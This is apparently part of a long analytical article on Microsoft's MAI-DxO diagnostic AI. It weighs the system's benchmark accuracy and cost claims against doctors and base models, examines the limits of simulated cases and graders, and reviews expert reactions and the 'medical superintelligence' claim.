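Microsoft's first reason for recruiting only generalists, which Nori and colleagues gave in the preprint, was that the journal cases cover so many kinds of disease. A generalist is at least trained to make a first assessment of any patient, while a specialist would be outside their field most of the time. Nori and colleagues also argued that language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, so no single doctor is a natural equivalent.

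This is a good reason to choose generalists if the study has to use one doctor at a time. It supports the conclusion that MAI-DxO can cover more of medicine than one person can. But it is also a reason to test a team, because hospitals use teams to cover the same breadth.

The other argument is that medical expertise is scarce, which King had emphasised to TechCrunch. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues suggested that the gains could matter most to clinicians in remote and under-resourced places. A patient there may have no specialist to see, and the realistic alternative to AI is one generalist with some books and an internet connection. For that patient, the aided doctors are close to the right comparison, and the system's 83% accuracy against their 36% is a strong reason to test it further.

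In the SDBench simulation, a doctor or an AI can order a biopsy or a genetic test and get the result immediately, but a remote clinic may be unable to offer either test. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that a practical system would have to account for which tests are available locally and how long the results take.

The shortage argument doesn't support Microsoft's larger ambition. Сизов reports that Microsoft defines medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and coordination, at every stage of care. Those health systems have specialists, and their doctors talk to one another. Beating a generalist who works alone, whether by a factor of two or four, doesn't show that MAI-DxO could outperform them.

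## How much did Microsoft's system add to the underlying models?

With GPT-5 as the base model, MAI-DxO raised accuracy on the journal cases by about four percentage points and cut the estimated test cost by about a third. It improved accuracy far more with some other models. On the emergency cases, it made almost no difference to accuracy or cost.

On the day the paper came out, TechCrunch pointed out the importance of the base models. Begeek listed the limited gains on emergency cases among its key points.

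### Accuracy with and without MAI-DxO

Microsoft tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, both on their own with a short, simple prompt and inside MAI-DxO. The table shows the results from TechCrunch's article, as Сизов reports them.

| Base model | Cases | Correct alone | Correct with MAI-DxO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Journal cases | 78.9% | About 83% | About 4 |
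| GPT-5.5 | Journal cases | 72% | Almost 87% | Almost 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Journal cases | 46.4% | Almost 69% | About 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Emergency cases | About 85% | About 85% | About 0 |

The 83% figure in most news reports matches MAI-DxO's score with GPT-5. The system scored higher with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

How much MAI-DxO added depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5, the combination that made the headlines, it beat the aided doctors by 47 points on the journal cases. GPT-5 alone beat them by about 43 points, so MAI-DxO's panel of simulated doctors accounted for less than a tenth of the lead. By the same calculation, the panel accounted for a bit under a third of the lead with GPT-5.5 and about two-thirds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker Google model.

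Four points is also a small difference on 304 cases, about 13 more correct diagnoses. In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues found a similar gain with OpenAI's o3, from 78.6% alone to 81.9% with one panel and no spending limit. That gain was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly have been chance. The gains were significant for all but one of the other fourteen models, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

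Gemini 2.5 Flash solved fewer than half of the journal cases on its own and more than two-thirds with MAI-DxO. That was still about ten percentage points below GPT-5 with a simple prompt and no MAI-DxO. Someone using Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore have gained more accuracy by switching to GPT-5 than by adding MAI-DxO.

The gains also depend on the simple prompt that MAI-DxO was compared with. In the preprint, that prompt described the model as a diagnostic assistant, gave instructions for ordering tests and asking questions, and included a reminder to ask for enough of both. It didn't mention cost or suggest looking for evidence against a favourite diagnosis. Some of the panel's advantage might come from adding this advice rather than from using five characters, in which case one longer prompt could achieve much of the same effect. Comparing MAI-DxO with such a prompt would be a better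 test of the panel itself.

### Why did GPT-5.5 do worse than GPT-5 on its own?

GPT-5.5 scored about seven points below its predecessor when both worked alone on the journal cases, which is the oddest result in the table. Sizov gives no explanation for it.

With only a simple prompt, GPT-5.5's problem on the journal cases seems more likely to have been how it investigated them than a lack of medical knowledge. The same model solved almost 87% of the cases when it ran inside MAI-DxO, and it also did well on the emergency cases without help.

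GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher estimated test cost alone than with MAI-DxO, so it apparently ordered plenty of tests, but it still got the wrong answer more often. This suggests that it chose tests poorly or didn't revise its first diagnosis. It seems less likely that it stopped investigating too early, as weaker models did in the preprint. Nori and colleagues described those models as achieving a "false economy" because they considered too few diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

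In the preprint, Nori and colleagues suggested more generally that models given a simple prompt may fall back on habits from post-training, the stage in which developers prepare a model for general use. Those habits can work for everyday requests but not for a long diagnostic puzzle, and MAI-DxO's instructions may override them. They were guessing about an earlier generation of models. The same explanation could fit GPT-5.5, but nobody has shown that it does.

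MAI-DxO helped most where a model scored low on its own, but that doesn't necessarily mean it mainly helps weak models, because the low scorers included GPT-5.5, a newer model from a leading company. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 lowered the score by seven points with the simple prompt but raised it by almost four inside MAI-DxO. This is probably the best argument for orchestration in the results.

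### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that accuracy gains naturally shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. A spokesperson added that MAI-DxO helps with the wider problem of improving both accuracy and cost.

MAI-DxO raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the journal cases by 22 points and GPT-5's by only 4, partly because Gemini had more room to improve. Working alone, Gemini got more than half the cases wrong, while GPT-5 got 21% wrong. It is fairer to compare the share of errors that MAI-DxO removed, which was about a fifth for GPT-5, two-fifths for Gemini and more than half for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 still benefited least, but its contrast with Gemini is less dramatic by this measure.

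A ceiling doesn't explain the results on the emergency cases as well. MAI-DxO's announced score on them was 80%, apparently with GPT-5, and Сизов reports that GPT-5 did about as well alone. GPT-5.5 reached 85% on the same cases, so the panel had room to improve on GPT-5's score.

A simpler explanation is that the emergency cases are more ordinary than the journal cases. Dr. Challenger, the devil's advocate, is useful when the obvious diagnosis is wrong, which happens often in cases that a medical journal chose because they were instructive. If the obvious diagnosis is usually right, Dr. Challenger has fewer errors to catch. The remaining errors might come from missing knowledge, which five characters running on the same model can't supply.

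The spokesperson's point about cost is stronger for the journal cases. With o3, Nori and colleagues found that the single panel significantly reduced estimated test cost, by 40%, but did not significantly improve accuracy. On the emergency cases, costs were similar with and without MAI-DxO for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These cases are probably closer to a hospital's everyday cases, so the benefit of orchestration there is still unclear.

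### How SDBench prices a case

In SDBench, each visit costs $300 plus the price of any tests. A visit ends when the diagnostician orders a test, so asking ten questions and then ordering a blood test costs $300 plus the test. Asking five of those questions after the test instead would bring the cost to $600 plus the test.

Nori and colleagues describe one case in which a good question saved a lot of money. The patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had become intoxicated by swallowing hand sanitiser. Used on its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning and ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Its final diagnosis was wrong, and the estimated cost was $3,431.

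In MAI-DxO's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient, played by the Gatekeeper, admitted swallowing some. The panel then ordered a toxic alcohol test, which showed raised acetone, and reached the right diagnosis for $795, which was 77% less than o3's total. If the case took a single visit, the questions cost $300 and the tests $495.

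The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so its saving may not be typical. It illustrates their view that o3 alone ordered reasonable tests for the diseases it was considering, but didn't choose them by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. 凤凰网 gives the example of two diagnoses that both fit a patient's symptoms, where a test is of limited value if no possible result would help to tell them apart.

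It also shows how much the pricing rules reward questions. Once a visit has begun, further questions are free, although a real doctor's time costs money. A system that asks fifteen questions before its first test is charged the same $300 as a doctor who asks two. This is a sensible simplification, since talking to a patient usually costs less than an MRI scan, but it favours a diagnostician that can keep asking questions without tiring.

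The estimated test cost is more useful as a measure of how sparingly a system orders tests than as an estimate of the actual bill. Harsha Nori and colleagues included costs to discourage systems from ordering every available scan and biopsy. They treat price as a rough proxy for how invasive a test is, how long the result takes and what insurers allow. Nori told Reuters that the team was measuring "how judiciously and carefully" the system investigates.

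### What does the $8,400 for GPT-5 mean?

According to Сизов, GPT-5 alone cost about $8,400 per journal case, and MAI-DxO cut this by about $3,000, to roughly $5,400. These can't be computing costs, despite the article's description, because running o3 inside MAI-DxO cost only about $0.15 per case in the preprint.

The dollar amounts fit the cost of simulated visits and tests. By that measure, o3 alone cost $7,850 per case in 2025, close to GPT-5's figure. GPT-5's cost was therefore high because it ordered a lot of tests, not because it needed a lot of computing.

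Because the $3,000 is a test cost, Microsoft's customers would save something only if they had been planning to let GPT-5 order tests without restriction. If it were a computing cost, they would save it on every case by using a more efficient program.

### Was MAI-DxO cheaper than doctors?

In 2025, one version was cheaper than doctors, but the most accurate versions were more expensive. The table shows the preprint's cost estimates. As with accuracy, the doctors' figures cover only the newest 56 journal cases, while the AI figures cover all 304.

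| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The budget version cost 19% less than the doctors, which is the source of Microsoft's claim of a 20% saving. The version with no limit cost 60% more than the doctors. The ensemble cost well over twice as much as the doctors, because its total includes every test ordered by any of its panels, with duplicates counted once.

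TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* combined the best numbers from two versions of MAI-DxO in the rest of its headline, "85.5% Accuracy, 20% Cheaper Than Doctors". No version achieved both the accuracy and the saving.

Windows Central made a different mistake about the 2025 results, writing that the tool was much cheaper than the standard fee for seeing a health practitioner. SDBench can't show this, because it uses the same $300 cost per visit for MAI-DxO and human doctors. Any saving has to come from fewer visits or cheaper tests.

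The cost claim is harder to check for 2026, because Reuters reported that diagnosis cost less with MAI-DxO than with doctors but gave no amounts. At about $5,400 per case, MAI-DxO on GPT-5 would have cost far more than the doctors in the 2025 study. The doctors in the new study may have spent more than those in 2025, especially if they could look up further tests to order, or Reuters may have been describing a cheaper version of the system.

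The low-cost version in EconoTimes' report and the "half or a third" in 박's don't show whether the system spent less than doctors, because both comparisons are with other systems. If 박's comparison is with GPT-5 alone, half would be $4,200 and a third $2,800. Only the lower figure is below the $2,963 that doctors spent in 2025.

Comparing totals is arguably unfair to the AI, though. The doctors' $2,963 resulted in a correct diagnosis only one time in five, so each correct diagnosis cost almost $15,000, compared with about $3,000 for the budget version of MAI-DxO. A patient whose doctor hasn't found the answer will usually need more tests, which SDBench doesn't count, but a specialist who sees the patient on referral might need only one.

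### Why a lower estimate isn't a saving for a hospital

EconoTimes put the limit plainly: the calculations don't represent hospital spending or savings that anyone has observed in practice.

The biggest problem is that the $3,000 saving is measured against GPT-5 on its own. That figure is relevant to a hospital only if GPT-5 already orders its tests without supervision. A hospital where doctors order the tests needs a comparison with those doctors, including the specialists, on its own patients.

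A hospital would probably show doctors MAI-DxO's suggestions rather than replace their choices with the system's. If doctors ordered everything they had planned and then added what the system suggested, spending would go up.

The prices are also rough. Nori and colleagues call their estimates "first-order approximations" and say real costs vary by region, health system, insurer and provider. The estimates leave out the time doctors spend reporting results, the upkeep of machines and patients' travel. SDBench applies the same prices to every diagnostician, so it can still show that one orders a more expensive set of tests than another, but not how much a hospital in the United States or elsewhere would save.

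The price of a test also differs from what a hospital saves by not doing it. A hospital that does one fewer MRI scan still has to pay for the scanner and most of the staff. The patient or insurer may save the full price, while the hospital loses the income.

Carvalho and colleagues suggested in a 2025 BMJ commentary that Microsoft's claimed 20% cut in testing costs could help reduce the estimated 25% of healthcare spending that provides little value. But the 20% came from some of the hardest cases that a leading journal had published, and few patients need that kind of investigation. Wasteful testing also happens among people who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong. The journal cases include no such patients, so the system could still order too many tests for someone with an ordinary headache.

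## What can historical and simulated cases show?

Reporters usually treated the study's artificial setting as a single caveat. International Business Times UK referred to "controlled simulation conditions". PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*, which covered the 2025 version, repeated Microsoft's admission that it had used curated case records, not live patients. In their BMJ commentary, Carvalho and colleagues objected that such conditions "strip away the complexity of real-world clinical practice".

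The study's biggest weakness is its choice of cases, because the journal cases can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. The Gatekeeper's invented test results are also a weakness, though their effect is hard to measure. Memorised cases and marking errors seem unlikely to explain much of the AI's lead.

### Rare diseases and false alarms

Medical students learn that when they hear hoofbeats, they should think of horses, not zebras, meaning that a common illness is usually more likely than a rare one. The Stack alluded to this saying in a 2025 subheading about MAI-DxO: "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?"

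The *New England Journal of Medicine* chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive. Microsoft used 304 consecutive cases, so it couldn't pick those that suited its system, but the sample still reflected the journal's preference for rare diagnoses. Nori and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that none of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition. They therefore couldn't measure the false positive rate, which is how often a system finds a disease in people who don't have it. They also didn't know whether MAI-DxO's gains would carry over to everyday illness.

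The format of the test makes this worse. The opening summary of the Erdheim-Chester case ends with "A diagnosis was made", so the diagnostician knows there is something to find. SDBench also has no option to wait a week and see whether the symptoms clear up, which is often what a family doctor would sensibly do. Favouring rare diagnoses is a good strategy in a test like this, and a doctor who follows the usual habit of favouring common ones will lose points. The choice of cases may therefore have raised the AI's score and lowered the doctors'.

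Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system detects 90% of serious rare diseases and wrongly suggests such a disease in 5% of patients without one.

| Invented setting | Patients | Have a serious rare disease | Correctly detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| Specialist referral clinic | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
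| Ordinary clinic | 10,000 | 10 | 9 | About 500 | Under 2% |

The system is equally good in all three settings. On the published puzzles, it scores 90% and raises no false alarms, because every patient has a serious disease. In the ordinary clinic, it finds nine of the ten people who are seriously ill, but it also raises false alarms for about 500 others, some of whom will have unnecessary scans or biopsies.

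MAI-DxO's real false alarm rate could be far below 5%. Dr. Hypothesis is supposed to rank diseases by probability, and the base models have presumably learned that most headaches are harmless. But even a rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false alarms for every nine correct alarms in the ordinary clinic.

MAI-DxO did about as well on the newest 56 cases, which its developers hadn't seen, as on the rest. This suggests that Microsoft hadn't tuned it too closely to particular cases. But those 56 came from the same journal series, so a system biased towards rare diseases would have passed this check easily.

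### Tidy answers and invented results

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, a 2024 paper, criticized tests that give a model all the evidence at the start. SDBench avoids this problem, but the evidence it returns is much neater than what a patient would provide.

In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO asked the patient to describe her main problems "in your own words". The Gatekeeper's reply listed "progressive dyspnea on exertion", "orthopnea requiring three pillows" and "postprandial nausea". Hardly any patients talk like this. A clinician had already done part of the diagnosis by translating the woman's complaints into medical terms, working out when each one began and leaving out whatever seemed irrelevant.

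Several of MAI-DxO's questions also had four or five parts. One covered when the patient's breathlessness and swelling had started, how fast they had progressed, what made them better or worse, and how severe they were now. The Gatekeeper's reply covered nearly all of this in a few sentences, but a breathless 63-year-old might well have forgotten the first half of the question by the end.

Real patients also hide things. In the hand sanitiser case, the simulated patient admitted drinking it as soon as the panel asked. A real patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal might deny it, and the panel would then have to find the answer through tests or by winning the patient's trust.

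The doctors entered their requests one at a time, while MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests together. When Nori and colleagues reran MAI-DxO on the newest 56 cases with one request per turn, its accuracy stayed at 83.9%, and its estimated test cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991 per case.

The invented results are a problem because the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it generates them. In the Erdheim-Chester case, the panel ordered a biopsy and noted that foamy histiocytes positive for the marker CD68 and negative for CD1a would prove the disease. The Gatekeeper then invented a biopsy result with exactly that pattern. The panel also noted that symmetrical hardening in the shafts of the leg bones would be highly suggestive, and the invented X-rays showed it.

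Real tests might well have given the same results. But real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue or come back inconclusive, and a model that writes results to fit a known diagnosis may make them too typical. Overly typical results would help any diagnostician who had already thought of the right disease and ordered the right test, which MAI-DxO did more often than the doctors. In this case, the diagnosis also rested on real evidence, the positive BRAF mutation test.

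Nori and colleagues' defence is that the Gatekeeper's original reply, that a result was not available, gave clues away.

Another benchmark, MedR-Bench, has kept replies of this kind. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, analysed its released conversations, which cover seven models and 957 case reports. They examined whether a first reply that no relevant test information was available was associated with longer conversations, up to the benchmark's limit of five responses. They warned that when a model stops asking depends on the model, the simulator's replies and the rules of the exchange, and that these are hard to separate using overall scores. The same applies to SDBench, where MAI-DxO's 83% reflects both the system and this particular Gatekeeper, and another simulator could produce a different score.

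Microsoft's main safeguard was the physicians' review of 508 Gatekeeper replies, which found no leaked diagnoses. This makes frequent, obvious leaks unlikely, but the review could have missed rare ones. If one reply in 200 gave away the diagnosis, a sample of 508 would have about an 8% chance of containing no leaks. At that rate, leaks would affect about one case in ten if each case had 21 replies, as in the Erdheim-Chester example.

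The reviewers were also looking for replies that broke the rules, and a suspiciously perfect biopsy result doesn't break any. A more informative test would compare accuracy between cases where the Gatekeeper invented many of the results and cases where it invented few. The preprint doesn't include this comparison.

### Had the models seen the cases before?

A base model trained on a case might reproduce the published diagnosis instead of working it out. Some of the journal cases date back to 2017, and although they are behind a paywall, Nori and colleagues accepted that some models could have been trained on them.

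Most of the newest 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so MAI-DxO should have done worse on them if it relied heavily on memory. Running on o3, it got 83.9% of them right, compared with 81.9% of all 304 cases for the version with no spending limit.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. With 56 cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and the newest cases may have been easier. The preprint also overstates the check in a figure caption, where it describes the newest cases as "provably outside the training corpora". In the main text, it makes that claim only about the majority of them.

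The Erdheim-Chester case is the clearest example of a diagnosis that memorization can't explain, because the researchers ran the case on the day the journal published it.

The check is less useful for newer models. GPT-5.5's training data, for example, could include every case in the preprint. But if memorizing cases helped much, GPT-5.5 should have beaten GPT-5 on the journal cases when each model was used alone, and it did worse. A cleaner test would use only cases published after a model's release. Outsiders with access to the cases could now try this.

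Nori and colleagues explain on the project's web page that the published headline scores combine the validation and test sets. Developers normally use validation cases to compare versions of a system, so part of the score may come from cases that influenced the design. This seems to have made little difference in the preprint, where MAI-DxO did about equally well on both sets.

### How reliable is the Judge?

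In the preprint, the Judge ran on o3, which was also the base model for the best version of MAI-DxO. The in-house physicians who checked the Judge's marking found little sign that it was lenient toward answers from the same model, and when they disagreed with a mark, they usually thought it too strict.

Marking errors on this scale can't explain a 47-point lead. Even if all five of these disagreements had concerned MAI-DxO, they would have changed its score on the newest 56 cases by less than nine points, and most would have raised it.

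Nori and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.87 for the human doctors' diagnoses and 0.70 for MAI-DxO's. Most of MAI-DxO's answers were right, so two graders would often have agreed by chance, and a few disagreements then lower kappa a lot. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Judge was much worse at grading the AI.

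The graders worked for Microsoft, so an outside panel would be more convincing. Still, I worry more about what the Judge doesn't grade than about its accuracy.

The Judge scores only the final diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covered a study in *JAMA Network Open* by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. They found that language models were good at final diagnoses but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. A doctor who consults an AI early in a case needs a good list more than a final diagnosis. Dr. Hypothesis keeps such a list and may do better than the models in Rao's study, but SDBench does not score the list.

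Researchers can grade the intermediate steps of a diagnosis. For *ER-REASON*, a benchmark built from emergency room notes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), two emergency physicians annotated 194 patient encounters to test how a diagnostician's beliefs change as new information arrives.

The Judge's score also doesn't account for the risk of tests to the patient. A correct diagnosis gets the same score whether it followed an unnecessary biopsy or a blood test, and the cost estimate reflects the biopsy's risk only to the extent that its price does. Nori and colleagues listed risk and discomfort among the factors that a practical system would have to account for.

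### Do the emergency cases solve these problems?

The emergency cases help with selection and memorisation, but they are still simulated, and they may include few people with nothing seriously wrong.

They come from MIMIC, a collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Johnson and colleagues note that emergency patients range from people with mild abrasions to people with life-threatening heart complications, so the hospital saw the kind of patient that the journal leaves out. Whether SDBench includes those patients depends on how Microsoft chose its cases, which Nori and colleagues don't explain on the project's web page.

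However, they compare the cases to discharge summaries, which hospitals write mainly for patients they have admitted. The set therefore probably includes few people whom the emergency doctors reassured and sent home. If so, it can't show much about false alarms either.

*ER-REASON* covers a wider range of patients, including all adults aged 18 to 85 who came to UCSF's emergency room between March 2022 and March 2024 and whose record gave a specific diagnosis. This rule still excludes some of the patients who matter most for measuring false alarms. A benchmark has no published answer to use for someone whose chest pain went away without anyone finding out why.

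Turning hospital records into test cases also loses information. A doctor writing a discharge summary usually knows the diagnosis and concentrates on the findings that turned out to matter. The Gatekeeper therefore has a clearer account than the emergency staff had, and must invent results for anything the summary omits.

Removing identifying details can also remove useful clues. MIMIC's creators replaced names and other identifiers in the free text with underscores and shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, so a diagnostician can't tell which outbreaks were under way at the time. Johnson and colleagues also warn of implausible values and missing documentation. Many of the patients' chest X-rays are available in a linked database, but SDBench uses only text.

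The correct answers may also be less certain. The diagnoses in the emergency part of MIMIC are billing codes that trained staff assigned after discharge. If SDBench's answer key relies on codes like these, or on hurried summaries, some of its answers will be vague or wrong, and correct diagnoses will sometimes lose marks.

A less reliable answer key for the emergency cases could help explain why MAI-DxO did slightly worse on them than on the journal cases, even though the doctors did better. Memorisation is another possible explanation, since access to MIMIC is restricted and models are less likely to have trained on it than on famous journal cases. But if memorisation were the cause, GPT-5.5 working alone should also have done worse on the emergency cases, and it did much better. The answer key seems at least as plausible an explanation.

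A separate study offers some evidence that AI can do well without such tidy records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported on research from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, which *Science* published in April. The researchers tested an OpenAI reasoning model in a series of experiments, one of which used real cases from the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses of these cases at three points, from triage, when doctors know least, to admission. Across the experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

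This makes it less likely that Microsoft's result is due only to tidy case reports. But these were also past patients, whose doctors had already decided what to ask, what to write down and which tests to order.

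## What did outside experts say?

Few independent experts commented in the October 2026 coverage, so most outside opinion of MAI-DxO dates from the 2025 preprint. Experts in both years broadly agreed that the accuracy was impressive, but they wanted to see the system work with real patients before concluding that it would improve care.

Microsoft's Suleyman made the claim that drew the most attention when he called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". The study supports a much smaller claim, because it compared the system with individual doctors and tested only diagnosis.

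### One doctor's verdict in 2026

Yusuf Yeşil published a short verdict on the day the paper came out. He is a medical doctor and a specialist in clinical biochemistry, the laboratory testing of blood and other samples. He doesn't work for Microsoft, but he founded a health AI business, so he has a commercial interest in the field.

Yesil called the result a measurable step forward "on paper", but cautioned that "diagnostic accuracy is not patient outcome." He argued that a test on past cases can't prove a tool is ready to replace a doctor's judgement at the bedside, and that simulated case files lack the noise, gaps and surprises of hospital work.

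His conclusion is sound, but he gets some details wrong. He describes the cases as "static board-style", like the exams doctors take to qualify in a specialty, although Microsoft built SDBench to avoid that kind of test. He also calls such tools "sophisticated lookup engines", which is hard to reconcile with the Erdheim-Chester case, since MAI-DxO solved it on the day the journal published it. He writes that trials are starting at both Beth Israel Deaconess and the Mayo Clinic, but Microsoft's project with Mayo concerns a different model.

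None of these errors affects his main point. Even a perfectly realistic simulation would not show whether doctors would follow the system's advice, or whether patients would be better off if they did.

The journal's peer reviewers also judged the work privately. In *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good at*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, Yildirim (2026) called publication in *Science* a major step towards validating the findings. Peer review makes it less likely that a paper contains a basic error in method or overstates its results. But reviewers don't usually rerun experiments, and approving a paper about a simulation doesn't mean that they would approve the system for use in a hospital.

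### Reactions to the 2025 preprint

WIRED magazine asked two outside scientists about the preprint in June 2025. David Sontag, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked that the test resembled the way doctors work and that Microsoft had taken care over possible biases. He was more cautious about the comparison with doctors, who had not been allowed their usual tools. He was also unsure whether the cost figures would hold in practice, because doctors consider things the AI might not, such as whether a patient could tolerate a procedure.

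Sontag co-founded Layer Health, a start-up that makes medical AI tools, so he may have reason to play down another company's product or to talk up the field. He did neither very strongly in his comments.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California who has written widely about AI in medicine, was impressed that the system had tackled such complex cases. He and Sontag thought the next step should be a clinical trial with real doctors and patients.

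A general practitioner writing as superdocteurs in a French-language newsletter concluded in *Vers la superintelligence médicale?* that AI could now reason. The practitioner credited MAI-DxO with choosing tests better and with less anchoring bias, the habit of clinging to a first idea, and described its decisions as more rational than doctors' but without intuition.

The family doctor who writes the newsletter superdocteurs warned against extending the results to general practice because the test included too many rare diseases and no harmless ones. The doctor also objected that the test left out patients' emotions and how an illness unfolds over time, and that its costs were American and couldn't be applied directly to practices like the doctor's own.

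The BMJ commentary by Carvalho and colleagues, who thought the experiment too small and too artificial, was the most critical of the 2025 reactions.

These commentators disagreed mostly about emphasis. Topol found the AI's score remarkable because the cases were so hard. The family doctor thought their difficulty made the score less relevant to general practice, where few patients have the kind of disease written up in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

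### What did the experts ask for, and did they get it?

The table compares the experts' main requests from 2025 with the *Science* paper. Some experts asked for a change outright, while others made an objection that implies one.

| Request | Who raised it | Did the *Science* paper meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Let doctors look things up | Sontag, Carvalho and colleagues, superdocteurs | Yes, for one group of doctors on the journal cases |
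| Include more ordinary illness | superdocteurs | Partly, through the emergency cases |
| Let doctors consult colleagues | Carvalho and colleagues | No |
| Let doctors use medical images | Carvalho and colleagues | No, the Gatekeeper still answers in text |
| Measure costs in practice | Sontag | No, the costs are still estimates |
| Run a trial with real patients | Sontag, Topol | No, but Microsoft has announced a hospital study |

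Microsoft met the first request, which was the critics' main complaint, and the doctors remained far behind the AI.

Two of the unmet requests, for real costs and real patients, require a hospital's cooperation and a lot of time. Microsoft could have let doctors consult one another without either, by giving a generalist and a few specialists the same cases in the same chat window. Recruiting such a team would have cost more than recruiting doctors to work alone, but testing it would have answered the most common objection to the 2026 results and provided a first test of the superintelligence claim.

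### Is it a step towards "medical superintelligence"?

Suleyman has used almost the same phrase about two versions of the study. In June 2025 he told WIRED that Microsoft had taken "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", according to *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The system's headline accuracy did not rise between the 2025 and 2026 announcements, but the evidence improved. The *Science* paper had passed peer review and included a fairer comparison and a second set of cases. The 2026 announcement is therefore better read as confirming the 2025 advance than as reporting a new one.

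Microsoft's definition is demanding. It requires outperforming the strongest human-led health systems in both reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. Sizov took the definition from a kind of manifesto that the company released alongside the paper.

The study tested one part of doctors' reasoning, working out what is wrong with a patient. This is a large and difficult part of medicine, but doctors must also decide how to treat the illness, when to change the treatment and when to stop. SDBench ends once the diagnostician has named the disease. That is most of the job for the patient with scurvy, because the treatment is vitamin C, but many of the hardest decisions about a newly diagnosed cancer come after the diagnosis.

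The study didn't test coordination between people. In a hospital, coordination means getting the scan booked, sending the result to the right doctor and making sure the surgeon knows which medicines the patient takes. In the simulation, results arrive at once and there is only one patient. The five characters inside MAI-DxO divide up the work, but they share one model and one set of notes, so they can't lose a test result or fail to return each other's calls.

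No hospital team has taken the test, so nobody can say whether 83% is above or below the standard Microsoft has set itself.

The paper claims less than its publicity does. Yildirim quotes its statement that the system "substantially outperformed practicing generalist physicians", which is accurate. She also reports that Suleyman told The Verge, another technology site, that any real-world use would still require clinical testing. He evidently doesn't think the study alone justifies putting the system in charge of patients.

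His phrase is still defensible. A step can be small, and any system that met Microsoft's definition would need to be very good at diagnosis. MAI-DxO also got its score with general-purpose language models and a set of instructions, without a base model built for medicine. It can benefit from newer models as other companies release them, as it did with GPT-5.5. And if "medical superintelligence" meant only beating individual generalists at difficult diagnostic puzzles, the system would already qualify.

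The sceptical reply is that Microsoft chose the harder definition, and the study provides little evidence about most of it. OpenAI also deserves credit for much of the progress, since its GPT-5 did nearly as well on the journal cases without Microsoft's panel. Calling the result a step towards better AI diagnosis would be just as true and wouldn't suggest that AI could run a hospital.

The definition covers reasoning and coordination, but not whether patients recover. Сизов reports that Microsoft hopes to achieve better outcomes by working with clinicians and health systems. Still, a system could in principle meet the definition and do patients little good, for example if doctors ignored its advice or if the diseases it found had no treatment.

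### Suleyman's forecasts

Suleyman told TechCrunch that in 2027 AI will be on the verge of forecasting how a patient's record might develop, and drew an analogy with the breakthrough AI has already had in computer programming. He thinks such forecasts would be enormously valuable to a clinician. He also predicted that healthcare models will improve roughly tenfold within 24 to 36 months, which would be between October 2028 and October 2029.

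He bases both on what he calls a flywheel. A company releases a model, watches how people use it, finds the gaps, fixes them and releases a better version, which attracts more use. He says this happened first with chatbots, then with coding, and will begin next year with medical records and clinical decision support (software that advises doctors).

He is right that AI coding tools have improved very fast, and some of the same methods should carry over. But medicine gives slower and less reliable feedback. A programmer can run code and often learn within seconds whether it works. A doctor who sends a patient home may not find out for months whether the diagnosis was right, and may never find out if the patient goes to another hospital. Even if the patient gets better, the doctor may not know whether the treatment worked or the illness passed without it.

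Predicting a medical record is also a different task from the one in the study. A record contains what doctors did and what happened in the patient's body. A model could become good at predicting when a cardiologist will order a heart ultrasound without being able to identify which patients need one. A forecast that someone's kidneys will fail next year would be far more useful, if a doctor could act on it. MAI-DxO's results on SDBench are not evidence for or against either kind of forecast.

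Suleyman's tenfold prediction is hard to check because he doesn't give a measure for it. Accuracy on the journal cases can't rise tenfold from 83%. Errors could fall tenfold, from about 17% of cases to under 2%, but the published diagnoses and the Judge's marking may not be reliable enough to measure an error rate that low. Suleyman may have meant capability more broadly, but unless he specifies what he meant, people could reasonably disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.

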